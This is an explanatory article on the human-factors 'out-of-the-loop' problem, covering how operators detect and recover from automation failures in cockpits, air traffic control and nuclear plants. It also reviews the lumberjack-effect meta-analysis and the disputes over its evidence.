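# The out-of-the-loop performance problem: taking back manual control after automation fails

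## What is the out-of-the-loop performance problem?

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to perform badly when it fails and they must do its work by hand. They often step in late, do the wrong thing, or never realise that anything has gone wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined the problem in aircraft cockpits, power stations, chemical plants, air traffic control and, more recently, cars.

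In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Wiener and Curry describe an early case in which the autopilot of a Pan American Boeing 707 disengaged while the aircraft was cruising at 36,000 feet above the Atlantic. There was no jolt to alert the crew. The aircraft went into a steep descending spiral before the pilots acted, and it lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it. Student pilots learn to level the wings at the start of such a turn, but the crew did not do so because they did not know the autopilot had disengaged.

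An operator taking over may be slow to detect the failure or miss it altogether, struggle to decide whether to intervene, or not find the right action, according to Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Slides from SA Technologies, the company of the engineer Mica Endsley, divide the task into only two parts, detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in. An alarm helps a great deal with detection but may do very little to help the operator work out the system's state.

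### Who acts and who knows

"Loop" is a term from control engineering. An autopilot that holds altitude measures the aircraft's height, compares it with the height the pilot selected, moves the elevator to correct any difference, and measures again. Whoever does the comparing and moving is in the control loop. In everyday speech, someone who asks colleagues to "keep me in the loop" wants information and does not normally expect to act on it. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on AI oversight shift from one sense to the other. They also read the 1995 paper by Endsley and Esin Kiris, which popularized the phrase "out-of-the-loop performance problem", as mainly about the information loop.

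A person can be in one of these loops and out of the other. A pilot who watches the autopilot closely knows what is going on but is not acting. A driver lost in thought on a familiar road is acting and does not know. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, built their definitions on this pair. The sixteen authors came from universities, research institutes, government and carmakers in Europe, North America and Japan, and their early discussions showed that they did not agree even among themselves on what the loop was. They settled on this:

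| | Driver monitors the driving situation | Driver does not monitor it |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver has physical control** | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| **Automation has physical control** | On the loop | Out of the loop |

Monitoring here requires the driver to look and also to understand how the situation will develop, including what the automation is doing. Merat and colleagues also treat the positions as ranges on a continuum, because a steering system that keeps pushing against the driver's hands leaves the driver partly in control.

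Under this scheme, a driver who daydreams with both hands on the wheel is out of the loop but has no control to take back. The problem with automation therefore concerns people who supervise it, though it is less clear whether it concerns only inattentive supervisors. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count every supervisor as out of the loop, attentive or not, because the supervisor no longer has direct control. If an attentive supervisor recovers badly, that is an out-of-the-loop problem on their usage. On the later usage, the attentive supervisor is "on the loop", and the same result would show that being on the loop is not enough. Readers who mix the two usages will mistake this difference in terminology for a disagreement about facts.

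Immanuel Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, attributes the problem partly to the machine. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) describes people as out of the loop when they have no control, or even when they have no feedback on how the automation is performing. His example is a coffee maker on a timer. Its owner can sleep through the whole process, but an owner who had to supervise it overnight would need some indication of what stage it had reached and when the next was due to start. Without that feedback, even someone willing to monitor the machine could not do so.

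There is also more than one control loop. Merat and colleagues divide driving into three nested loops: steering and braking from moment to moment, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and choosing a route over minutes to hours. Wiener and Curry describe flying in the same way. A yaw damper suppresses oscillations too quick for a pilot to handle, the autopilot or the pilot holds the heading, and the outer loops cover navigation and flight planning. Being out of the loop is a concern only for loops that a person is supposed to be able to re-enter, which excludes yaw damping.

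### Supervising an autopilot

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system and monitors it instead of steering it directly. A pilot in cruise selects an altitude and a heading, the autopilot moves the control surfaces, and the pilot checks that the aircraft is doing what it should. Kaber and Endsley distinguish this from simple monitoring, where the person only waits for a critical event. A supervisor may also choose plans for dealing with faults, direct the system to a new goal, and decide from moment to moment which tasks to do by hand. In either role, the person may have to take direct control of a process that has gone wrong.

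What the supervisor needs at that point is situation awareness. Endsley's definition, which Merat and colleagues adopt, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Kaber and Endsley mention an accident that shows the three apart. A Boeing 747 over the Pacific was losing power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, the pilots were unaware of the trouble, and when the autopilot could no longer do the job the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. (Kaber and Endsley give the airline as Air China and the year as 1989; the event appears to be China Airlines Flight 006, in 1985.)

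For a pilot in that kind of cockpit, perception would be seeing that one engine's readings have dropped below the others, or that the controls are off-centre. Comprehension would be understanding that the aircraft is flying straight only because the autopilot is correcting for uneven thrust. Projection would be foreseeing that the aircraft will swing and roll towards the weak engine when the autopilot reaches the limit of its correction or disconnects. Each level depends on the one below. Gouraud and colleagues, following Endsley and Kiris, describe being out of the loop as the loss of one or more of these levels, and point out that a failure of perception damages everything above it.

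Situation awareness is a picture of the present and near future. A mental model is the operator's longer-lasting idea of how the system behaves, used to interpret readings and predict effects. For example, an autopilot can hide a failing engine by keeping the plane level. A pilot who knows this will glance at the position of the controls now and then, but one who assumes that level flight means healthy engines can read the instruments correctly and still wrongly conclude that the engines are fine. SA Technologies lists poor mental models and system complexity among the reasons people misunderstand automation.

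### How much the machine does

Most automation is partial. One common scheme, which Raja Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000, divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An autopilot holding altitude does all four for that one task. A flight director, an instrument that computes steering commands and displays them to the pilot, does the first three and can leave the pilot to move the controls. The degree of automation depends on how many stages the machine covers and how much authority it has at each. A system that turns the aircraft unless the pilot objects has more authority than one that only suggests a new heading, and a system that turns without giving the pilot a chance to object has more still.

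Kaber and Endsley cut the task differently. They fold gathering and analysis into "monitoring" and split the choice into generating options and selecting one. From the combinations they built ten levels, of which five are enough to show the range:

| Level in Kaber and Endsley | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
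| Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In the table, "supervisory control" means one level near the top, which is narrower than the term's general sense. The hope behind such schemes is that an intermediate level can keep most of the machine's benefits and still keep the person involved.

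Warning systems are also automation, and they can fail too. Wiener and Curry plot the automation of control and the automation of monitoring as independent dimensions. Automating control leaves the human to monitor the computer, while automating monitoring means that the computer monitors the human. They report that the 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts, and the 747 had 455.

### Kinds of failure

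An automation failure is any event in which automation stops, acts wrongly or meets conditions it cannot handle, so that a person must step in. These events vary widely, and it helps to ask three questions about each.

The 707's disengagement was, for practical purposes, a silent failure. So was the failure that Kaber and Endsley describe at Detroit in 1987, where the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 had not set the flaps and slats for take-off and the automatic warning did not work. The crash killed everyone on board but one. Crews can also miss an alert that does work. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing-gear light when the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descent. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the chime of an altitude alert, but the crew never reacted, and the aircraft flew into the ground.

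Automation can fail because something breaks or because it works as designed in the wrong conditions. Wiener and Curry describe a clear case of the first kind, involving a Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft that had just left Los Angeles. It carried a device that senses a loss of power and turns the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, partly to prevent pilots from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. A broken hose triggered the device on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other one, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

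In another of their reports, an autopilot was following a radio beam down to a runway. The beam had a bend in it at 500 feet, and the aircraft pitched sharply down, though the autopilot appeared to be doing its job. The pilot was fully aware of the situation but did not react until the only way out was a very low pull-up, so knowing what is happening does not always lead to timely action.

Many failures of this sort involve a mode, a setting that determines what the automation controls and what the operator's inputs do. When the operator mistakes the mode, the automation is still obeying its settings, so it has no fault to report. Barshi thinks the loss of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, shot down in 1983, was probably due in part to the pilots not recognising that their 747 had stayed in "heading mode" instead of changing to "navigation mode". At Strasbourg in 1992, an Airbus A320 crew may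 have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. SA Technologies classes this as a possible mode error. Gouraud and colleagues note that the unit appeared on the selection button and not on the display.

A situation is non-routine if the operator has no practised response to it, or if it arrives when and how the operator did not expect. A familiar fault can therefore still be non-routine. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 at Denver whose stall warning went off as the aircraft reached take-off speed. Both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before, but they had only a split second to decide whether this one was false. They chose to stop, ran off the end of the runway and badly damaged the aircraft.

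### What researchers measure

Researchers studying the problem usually have a person work with automation for a while, then make it fail. They record whether the person notices, how long the response takes, whether it is the right one, and how well the person controls the system afterwards. Merat and colleagues report that driving studies commonly measure when drivers return their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, when and how hard they steer, and whether they avoid an obstacle. These measures are not interchangeable, because a driver can have both hands on the wheel within a second without yet knowing why the takeover was needed.

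For that reason many researchers also try to measure awareness directly. Some track where people look. Kaber and Endsley froze a simulation at random moments and asked their subjects about its current and future state.

All of these figures need a comparison, normally with people who were controlling the system by hand when the same event occurred. Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume drivers are out of the loop if they respond worse than manual drivers do. This is convenient, but a study that uses a bad response to identify the out-of-the-loop state cannot also use that response to show that the state does harm. Merat and colleagues also want the state kept separate from its consequences, and say that researchers must check monitoring separately before they call a driver "on" or "out of" the loop.

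### Where the idea came from

Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of the phrase to a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, who wrote of leaving the controller "out of the loop" while a computer directed the aircraft. Meilander saw this as an advantage. In 1980, Wiener and Curry asked whether cockpit automation had passed its best point. Cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate almost anything on the flight deck, and rising fuel prices made doing so attractive. They also raised the open question of whether people need a "warmup" period when switching from passive monitoring to active control.

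Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied operators of industrial plants, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator by automating whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, typically watching the automation and taking over when it fails. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for doing them.

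Automation makes both monitoring and taking over difficult. A takeover usually comes when something is wrong with the process, so it calls for unusual actions and more skill than average, but the operator has had less practice. If engineers install a computer because it makes decisions faster and with more variables than a person can handle, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

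Her paper argues from earlier studies of operators and from what she knew of working plants, and it reports no new experiment. For example, operators would arrive early to get the feel of a process before taking it over, and at one plant managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual. Her argument depends on the automation being good but incomplete, which describes most of what engineers have built since.

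The name became established in 1995, when Endsley and Kiris published an experiment on how people make decisions after an expert system that has been helping them navigate stops working. Merat and colleagues credit that paper and Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper with first making a loosely used phrase a formal concept.

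## How much worse do people perform after automation fails?

In one of the earliest experiments, Laurence Young found in the 1960s that people who watched a control task took two to five times as long to notice a fault as people who performed it. Wickens and Kessel (1977) built on his experiment in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*. Some later experiments found a smaller gap, others found none, and in some the watchers were faster. The results depend heavily on which fault the experimenters introduced and what else people had to do at the time.

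### Controlling against monitoring

Young found that subjects controlling a system noticed changes in how it responded much sooner than subjects who watched the display while someone else was in control. The display showed how far off target the system was, and the person in control tried to reduce the error. At some point Young changed either the system's sensitivity or its order. In a first-order system, the position of a stick sets the speed of whatever it controls, so centring the stick stops the movement. In a second-order system, the position sets the acceleration, so the movement continues after the stick returns to centre.

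Wickens and Kessel had five people track a moving target on a screen with a stick and, in other trials, watch an autopilot track it. In both roles, they had to detect changes in the order of the system's dynamics. They detected the changes faster when they were controlling, though slightly less accurately. Adding a second tracking task made detection worse in both roles, but making that task harder had no further effect.

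Wickens and Kessel attributed the controllers' advantage to proprioception, the sense of what one's own limbs are doing. When a system suddenly becomes sluggish, the person steering it starts to move the stick differently, perhaps reversing it earlier to avoid overshooting, and can feel the difference. Someone who is only monitoring the system has to detect the change from the screen. The controller also knows which movements of the target marker came from the stick, and so notices an odd response sooner.

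The evidence for the role of touch is mixed. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research for the MITRE Corporation, describes a follow-up in which the two researchers compared a joystick that resisted the hand with one that did not. They expected detection to be worse without the resistance, but it was no worse. This result counts against the simplest version of their explanation, although people can also feel the position of their hand on a free-moving stick.

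The direction of the result held up better than the explanation. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested eighteen people and found that controllers detected failures faster and more accurately than monitors. When people switched roles, practice at controlling the system made them better at monitoring it, but practice at monitoring didn't help those who went on to control. Kessel and Wickens had used a similar design with sixteen people in *The Internal Model* to separate the contributions of vision and touch.

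Given the transfer result, the 1977 experiment may understate the gap between controllers and monitors. Its five subjects served in both roles, so they brought a controller's knowledge of the system to their monitoring. A monitor who had never controlled the system by hand would probably have done worse.

### When monitors did better

In 1977 Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry published an experiment with the opposite result. According to Gawron, fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. They controlled both axes (sideways and up and down) by hand, left both to the autopilot, or controlled one while the autopilot controlled the other. The experimenters varied the wind and introduced failures on one axis or the other. Pilots took longer to detect failures on an axis they were flying by hand. They missed some of those failures, but none on an axis the autopilot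 controlled.

Wickens and Kessel point to several differences between Ephrath's landing experiments and Young's experiments. Young changed how the system responded to the controls, whereas Ephrath pushed the aircraft off its flight path. Holding the stick helps a person notice that the controls feel wrong, but it helps less in noticing that the aircraft is in the wrong place.

The two experiments also differed in how visible the fault was. Young's monitors watched a display that another person was controlling, and that person adapted to the fault, which partly hid it. Ephrath's autopilot did not adapt, so the error stayed on the pilot's instruments. Real autopilots often compensate, as the one on the 747 over the Pacific did while an engine lost power. In this respect, Young's experiment is closer to the dangerous case, in which the automation hides the fault.

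Workload may also have mattered. Wickens and Kessel report that Ephrath largely blamed the extra work of flying by hand, which left pilots less attention for spotting failures. Gawron writes that workload in the 1977 experiment rose as automation increased. If the two accounts concern the same data, they cannot both be right. Ephrath's explanation fits better with the finding that pilots missed failures only on the axes they were flying.

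Gawron favours William Rouse's 1981 reconciliation. Controlling helps people detect a failure when the control task itself supplies cues to it and they have enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise, controlling just adds work. A later experiment by Wickens and Kessel supports part of this, because the effect of extra work depended on its type. Mental arithmetic impaired detection in people who were monitoring, while a second tracking task impaired it in people who were controlling.

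Busy people can still detect fewer malfunctions when they monitor automation than when they do the task themselves, and Rouse's proposal does not imply otherwise. Gawron describes a study in which people did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an engine display also needed their attention. Those who handled the engine task themselves detected 70 per cent of malfunctions, and those who had automation for it detected fewer than 40 per cent. People were busy in both conditions, but with automation they had a reason to attend to something else.

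The kind of failure can make a large difference to performance even when the person's role stays the same. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, pilots monitored an autopilot during final approach. They missed 5 of 216 failures when the autopilot slowly drifted off course, and 39 of 216 when it went dead. Without a caution light, they took an average of 7.2 seconds to detect the drift and 15.7 seconds to detect the dead autopilot. Any single figure for how much worse people perform when out of the loop therefore depends heavily on how visible the experimenters made the failure.

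### Deciding without the expert system

These studies all measured detection, which is only the first step in recovery. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested what people did when they had to start making decisions again.

Endsley and Kiris had people work on a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They varied how much control people kept, from making every decision themselves to leaving every decision to the program. At the levels in between, the program offered advice, acted with the person's consent, or acted unless the person objected. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to navigate without it.

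People who had been working under full automation took longer to decide after it failed, and their slower decisions went with lower situation awareness. They had still taken in the basic information but were worse at comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For example, someone might remember hearing about a blocked road without having worked out which routes it ruled out. These effects were smaller under intermediate levels of control.

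Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. People making a decision have to work out how the facts bear on it, but they can skip that step when they watch a program decide. If so, telling people to watch more carefully would only partly help, because they had seen the information anyway. The experiment showed that awareness and decision speed fell together when people gave up control, but it did not measure passive processing directly.

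### Which part of the task matters

An expert system that makes every decision differs in many ways from no expert system, so the 1995 result doesn't show which part of the job people most need to keep. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, investigated this with thirty people on a simulated control task, using the scheme of levels from the previous section. The automation failed several times during the trials.

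While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer implement their decisions. When it failed, people who had handed over implementation recovered worse than those who had kept doing it themselves.

Automating the selection of options lowered workload and was associated with higher situation awareness, but it improved performance only slightly. Having the human and computer generate options together was worse than leaving the job to either one. This result doesn't fit a simple rule that more human involvement is better, since the person is more involved in shared option generation than when the computer generates the options alone.

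Endsley and Kiris found that people understood less when the computer took over the decisions, but Endsley and Kaber found that people could understand more when it took over part of the decision-making. The tasks differed, and choosing from a list of options is only one part of deciding what to do. Even so, the two results make it hard to predict how well someone will recover based only on how much the machine was doing.

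### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin, working with Wickens and two others, published a meta-analysis of experiments of this kind. They tested what they called the lumberjack effect, which predicts that a higher degree of automation would improve routine performance but worsen performance after a failure. The name comes from the idea that a taller tree has farther to fall.

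Onnasch and colleagues found eighteen experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments used different tasks and measures, and few reported the effect sizes that an ordinary meta-analysis combines, so the researchers worked with rankings instead.

The conditions in each experiment were first ranked by degree of automation, with manual control lowest. For example, a system that analysed information and chose an action ranked above one that only analysed information. The ranks show only the order of the conditions, so the step from rank 1 to rank 2 may differ in size from the step from 2 to 3.

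Next they ranked the results, giving two conditions different ranks if people performed significantly better in one than the other and treating them as tied otherwise. For performance after failure, they used only cases in which the automation broke down completely and people had to do the whole task by hand.

Finally they calculated Kendall's tau for each experiment, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how well two rankings agree. The calculation takes every possible pair of conditions. A pair is concordant if the condition with more automation also has the higher rank for performance, and discordant if it has the lower one. With ties, the formula is

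τ = (C − D) / √[(N − T₁)(N − T₂)]

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on each ranking.

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation. After a failure, the high-automation group performs significantly worse than the other two groups, which do not differ from each other. The group with more automation does worse in two of the three pairs, and the third pair is tied, so tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or −.82. If all three groups had differed in the predicted order, tau would be −1. If none had differed significantly, Onnasch and colleagues would have entered zero.

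They averaged the taus and tested whether each average differed from zero in the direction they expected:

| Outcome as degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Performance after return to manual | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The improvement in routine performance is the firmest result. The evidence for worse performance after a failure comes from nine experiments, of which five gave a negative tau, three gave a tau at or very near zero, and one gave a positive tau. The tests were one-tailed, so they counted only evidence in the predicted direction. That is defensible for a hypothesis with this much history, but a two-tailed test would double the p-values to about .06 for recovery and .10 for situation awareness. The experiments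 also disagreed more on situation awareness. Five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

The situation awareness result is also partly circular. Onnasch and colleagues counted both direct measures of awareness, such as questions put to the operator, and errors that suggested a lack of it, such as following wrong advice from the automation. A person who makes such an error may well have lost track of the situation, but the error is itself bad performance, so it isn't independent evidence that losing track causes bad performance.

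A tau of −.34 does not mean that people performed 34 per cent worse, and it does not measure the length of delays or the number of accidents. An experiment could score −1 for a delay of half a second if it had enough participants to detect it, while a small experiment could miss a delay of half a minute and score zero. Each experiment had equal weight in the average. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge the small number of studies and the coarse scoring, and suggest that the scoring may have led them to underestimate the trends. The coarse scoring can also make a modest difference look like a perfect relationship.

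Onnasch and colleagues regarded the lumberjack effect as fairly conclusively confirmed. They also rejected the idea that a medium degree of automation is generally best, because each increase seemed to improve routine performance but worsen recovery after a failure. Most of the participants were students, and researchers dispute how far the conclusion applies to trained operators.

### The boundary between advice and action

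The meta-analysis's most influential claim is that people perform worse after automation fails if it had been selecting actions rather than only analysing information. An aid that analyses information might indicate that a valve has stuck, while one that selects actions would also recommend a response. Onnasch and colleagues picked out six experiments in which the extra automation crossed this boundary, and reported an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after return to manual.

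The second figure looks like overwhelming evidence, but only two of the six experiments have a return-to-manual result at all. Their taus were −1 and −.82. The other four can show that action-selection automation helps while it is working, but they cannot show what happens when people have to do without it. (The individual taus for routine performance in the six average about .74, so the reported .68 is itself a little hard to reconstruct.)

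Both experiments behind the −.90 also came from the same three Berlin researchers, Juliane Reichenbach, Dietrich Manzey and Onnasch, two of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis. Nothing suggests that they did the experiments badly, but two studies from one group are a narrow basis for a general claim about automation. Other laboratories would need to find the same thing on other tasks before the boundary could count as established.

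Without these two experiments, the remaining seven return-to-manual taus average about −.17, and a one-tailed test on them gives a p-value of about .14, which would not normally count as evidence of an effect. The direction is still the predicted one, and seven experiments scored this coarsely could easily miss a real effect. But the claim that recovery gets steadily worse as automation increases depends a lot on two studies that crossed one particular boundary.

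The same two studies also give conflicting evidence about why recovery suffers. Situation awareness fell as automation increased in one study but did not change in the other, even though recovery in the second study got worse with every increase in automation (the lowest possible tau). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions helps people maintain the awareness they later need. That may be true, but only one of the two studies that provide their strongest evidence supports it.

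Endsley and Kaber's experiment is among the nine, and its tau for recovery was close to zero (.03). Automation still affected recovery in that experiment, since people did worse after they had stopped carrying out actions themselves. The harm depended on which function the computer had, so it did not follow a single ranking from less automation to more. Onnasch and colleagues instead identify giving up the choice of action as the critical step.

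### A larger test in air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared the two degrees of automation with many more people than the older experiments. At the University of Western Australia, 204 students worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation. They had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand off those leaving it, and prevent any two from passing too close together.

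Half the students had lower-degree automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely and others would collide or come too close, so the student still had to find the conflicts and tell an aircraft to climb. The other half had higher-degree automation, which found the conflicts and moved aircraft to resolve them. All the students had first practised doing the job by hand.

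Over three half-hour scenarios there were 30 conflicts, and the automation missed 6 of them. In these silent failures, the display still showed the automation as active, and the missed pair of aircraft kept flying towards each other without a highlight or a change of altitude. The student had to notice the conflict and resolve it.

Students with the higher-degree automation took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts than students with the lower-degree automation, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = .46). The two groups still overlapped a great deal. If response times followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen student from the higher-degree group would be slower than one from the lower-degree group about 63 times in 100.

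The two groups did not reliably differ in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The higher-degree group was slower, but mostly still in time. Outside the laboratory, a 12-second delay may not matter if there are two minutes before the aircraft get too close, but it would use up almost all of the available time if there are only fifteen seconds.

Students with the lower-degree automation may also have been faster partly because they were more ready to intervene. They raised more false alarms about pairs of aircraft that would have passed safely (d = .63). Their automation kept drawing attention to such pairs and left the decision to them, so they were in the habit of acting. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so it is unclear whether the faster group understood the traffic better or was just quicker to step in.

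The scoring method in the 2014 meta-analysis would leave out much of the detail in this experiment's results. It would reduce the difference in response time to a tau of −1, the strongest possible evidence for the lumberjack effect, and the accuracy result to zero. Those scores would not show that students were moderately slower and about equally likely to succeed. The experiment also compared two kinds of automation, so it does not show how either group would have compared with students who had controlled by hand throughout.

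### Workload, fatigue and trust

Griffiths and colleagues also wanted to know whether they could predict a bad recovery. The simulation paused every three minutes, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement with the task on scales from 1 to 10. The researchers compared each student's ratings before a failure with that student's own average, and each student's average with everyone else's.

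Students' odds of resolving a missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75 when they rated their workload one point above their own average, and by a factor of 1.40 when they rated their fatigue one point above it. Students who were generally more tired than others also resolved fewer missed conflicts, though this effect was smaller. With both groups combined, none of the four ratings predicted how quickly students responded.

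Even in the higher-degree group, students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when they felt busier than usual. They had aircraft to accept and hand off throughout, and at times they may have been too busy to check for conflicts. This complicates the usual explanation that people recover badly from highly automated work because they have too little to do and stop paying attention. Having too little to do may still be a problem over a long shift.

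When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were more likely to catch its failures, contrary to warnings about complacency. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students may have trusted it more because they better understood what it would and would not do. If so, they could also have known where to look for its mistakes.

That explanation needs caution because an earlier experiment by the same group suggested otherwise. In 2022 they tested 102 students with the same higher-degree automation and found that a rise in trust slowed later responses, especially among students who already trusted it more than others did. Becoming more tired also sped up responses among students with low overall fatigue. Neither result recurred in the 2025 experiment, where workload predicted accuracy even though it had predicted nothing in 2022.

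The later students had done an extra hour of conflict-detection work before the main task and reported more fatigue and workload, which might account for some of the change. The researchers doubt that the extra hour explains it, since students in the two experiments responded about equally quickly and accurately. The change could also be due to chance. With four ratings, two measures of recovery and several ways of comparing students, some relationships will look significant in one experiment but not in the next. The evidence for slower responses under higher-degree automation is stronger than the evidence for any of these predictors, because it agrees with earlier experiments and does not depend on picking out one rating from many.

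## Does the effect hold for trained operators in realistic work?

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students doing simplified tasks after a few hours of training. Jamieson and Skraaning argued in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that this evidence does not support predictions about complex work. Greg Jamieson is an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning works on the Halden project in Norway, which runs experiments in simulated nuclear control rooms. Their doubts had built up over many such experiments, and *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists studies going back to 1997.

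Only four of the eighteen experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had participants who were not students. In one, military personnel did a task outside their expertise, and in another they worked on a futuristic scenario. The third tested airline pilots and had a tau of +1 for routine performance, as the lumberjack effect predicts. But the fourth, which tested air traffic controllers, had a tau of zero on every measure, including performance after the return to manual control.

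A zero in that scoring means only that no difference was statistically significant. Endsley later pointed out that three of the four experiments had trends in the predicted direction. One had six participants (p = .16), one had three in each condition (p = .07), and the controllers' experiment had twenty (p = .14). Three trends in the same direction are more suggestive than one, although Endsley picked them out after the results were known.

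Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that anyone can rank real systems from less to more automated. They cited a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had based policies on a simple hierarchy of automation levels and later abandoned it. Pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in many ways, and these combinations have no single order. If researchers can't tell which combination is more automated, they can't use the lumberjack effect to make a clear prediction.

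### Eight crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested eight crews of three licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room of a nuclear plant. A computerized system helped the crews carry out operating procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

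The crews began with a routine test of the pressure relief system. For about half an hour they opened and closed sixteen pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed afterwards. One relief valve stuck open. The next step required a closed valve, so the automation could not continue. The right response was to close a block valve on the same line.

A disturbance then occurred elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a condenser cooling pump. The plant now needed its relief system, and the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the plant again needed the relief system with the stuck valve. The scenario had four versions, each with a different stuck valve and disturbance, and the experimenters assigned them to the four conditions at random.

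The crews did not respond more slowly or perform worse as automation increased, and their workload did not change as predicted. Their situation awareness scores rose (p = .01), whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a fall. The effect was large, with the level of automation accounting for about 30 per cent of the variation in scores after allowing for differences between crews.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in their 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of the four people who wrote it had also worked on the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and they returned to the argument in 2024, after Endsley repeated four of the objections and added her own.

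### Whether the automation failed

The first objection was that the procedure system kept working when the valve failed. Wickens and colleagues would have expected a test in which the system suddenly became unavailable, recommended a wrong step or failed to report a critical plant state. If an aid keeps working and helps people manage a fault elsewhere, more automation might well improve their performance.

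Jamieson and Skraaning answered that this definition of failure is too narrow. The automation could not proceed because the valve had not closed, and accidents often begin with a fault in something that the automation depends on. Endsley agreed with them on this point but on little else.

The stuck valve counts as an automation failure if the term covers conditions that the automation cannot handle, but it differs from the failures in the student experiments. In those experiments, people had to resume a job that the automation had been doing, such as finding conflicts between aircraft. In the plant, much of the difficulty lay in working out what to do about the valve, and a crew that had run the procedure by hand would have faced the same problem. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether more automation harms fault management in general, but a weaker test of whether it makes taking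 back manual control harder.

A related objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether the crews benefited from the automation before it failed. That benefit is half of the trade-off that the lumberjack effect describes. The experiment could still test the other half, worse performance after a failure, which is the half that matters for safety.

### Measuring what the operators knew

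The experimenters measured situation awareness by asking operators after each scenario to rate how important various process parameters had been, from 1 to 6. They scored each answer on whether it agreed with the judgement of subject-matter experts.

Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought the measure partly reflected general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that a questionnaire at the end of a scenario captures what operators have worked out by then, perhaps long after they needed to know it.

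General knowledge is the weaker explanation for the rise in scores with automation, because the same crews worked in all four conditions and a knowledgeable crew would have scored well in each. The other two objections are harder to answer. Operators using a more automated procedure display might learn which parameters matter but be slower to notice when one of them changes.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators dealt with the valve problem repeatedly throughout the scenario, so they didn't have to recall an isolated event. The researchers chose the questionnaire to avoid interrupting the crews and as a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking measure. In two earlier studies, the eye-tracking measure had a correlation of about .5 in magnitude with a method that pauses the simulation to ask questions. This supports the eye-tracking measure somewhat, but it doesn't show that the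 questionnaire measures the same thing.

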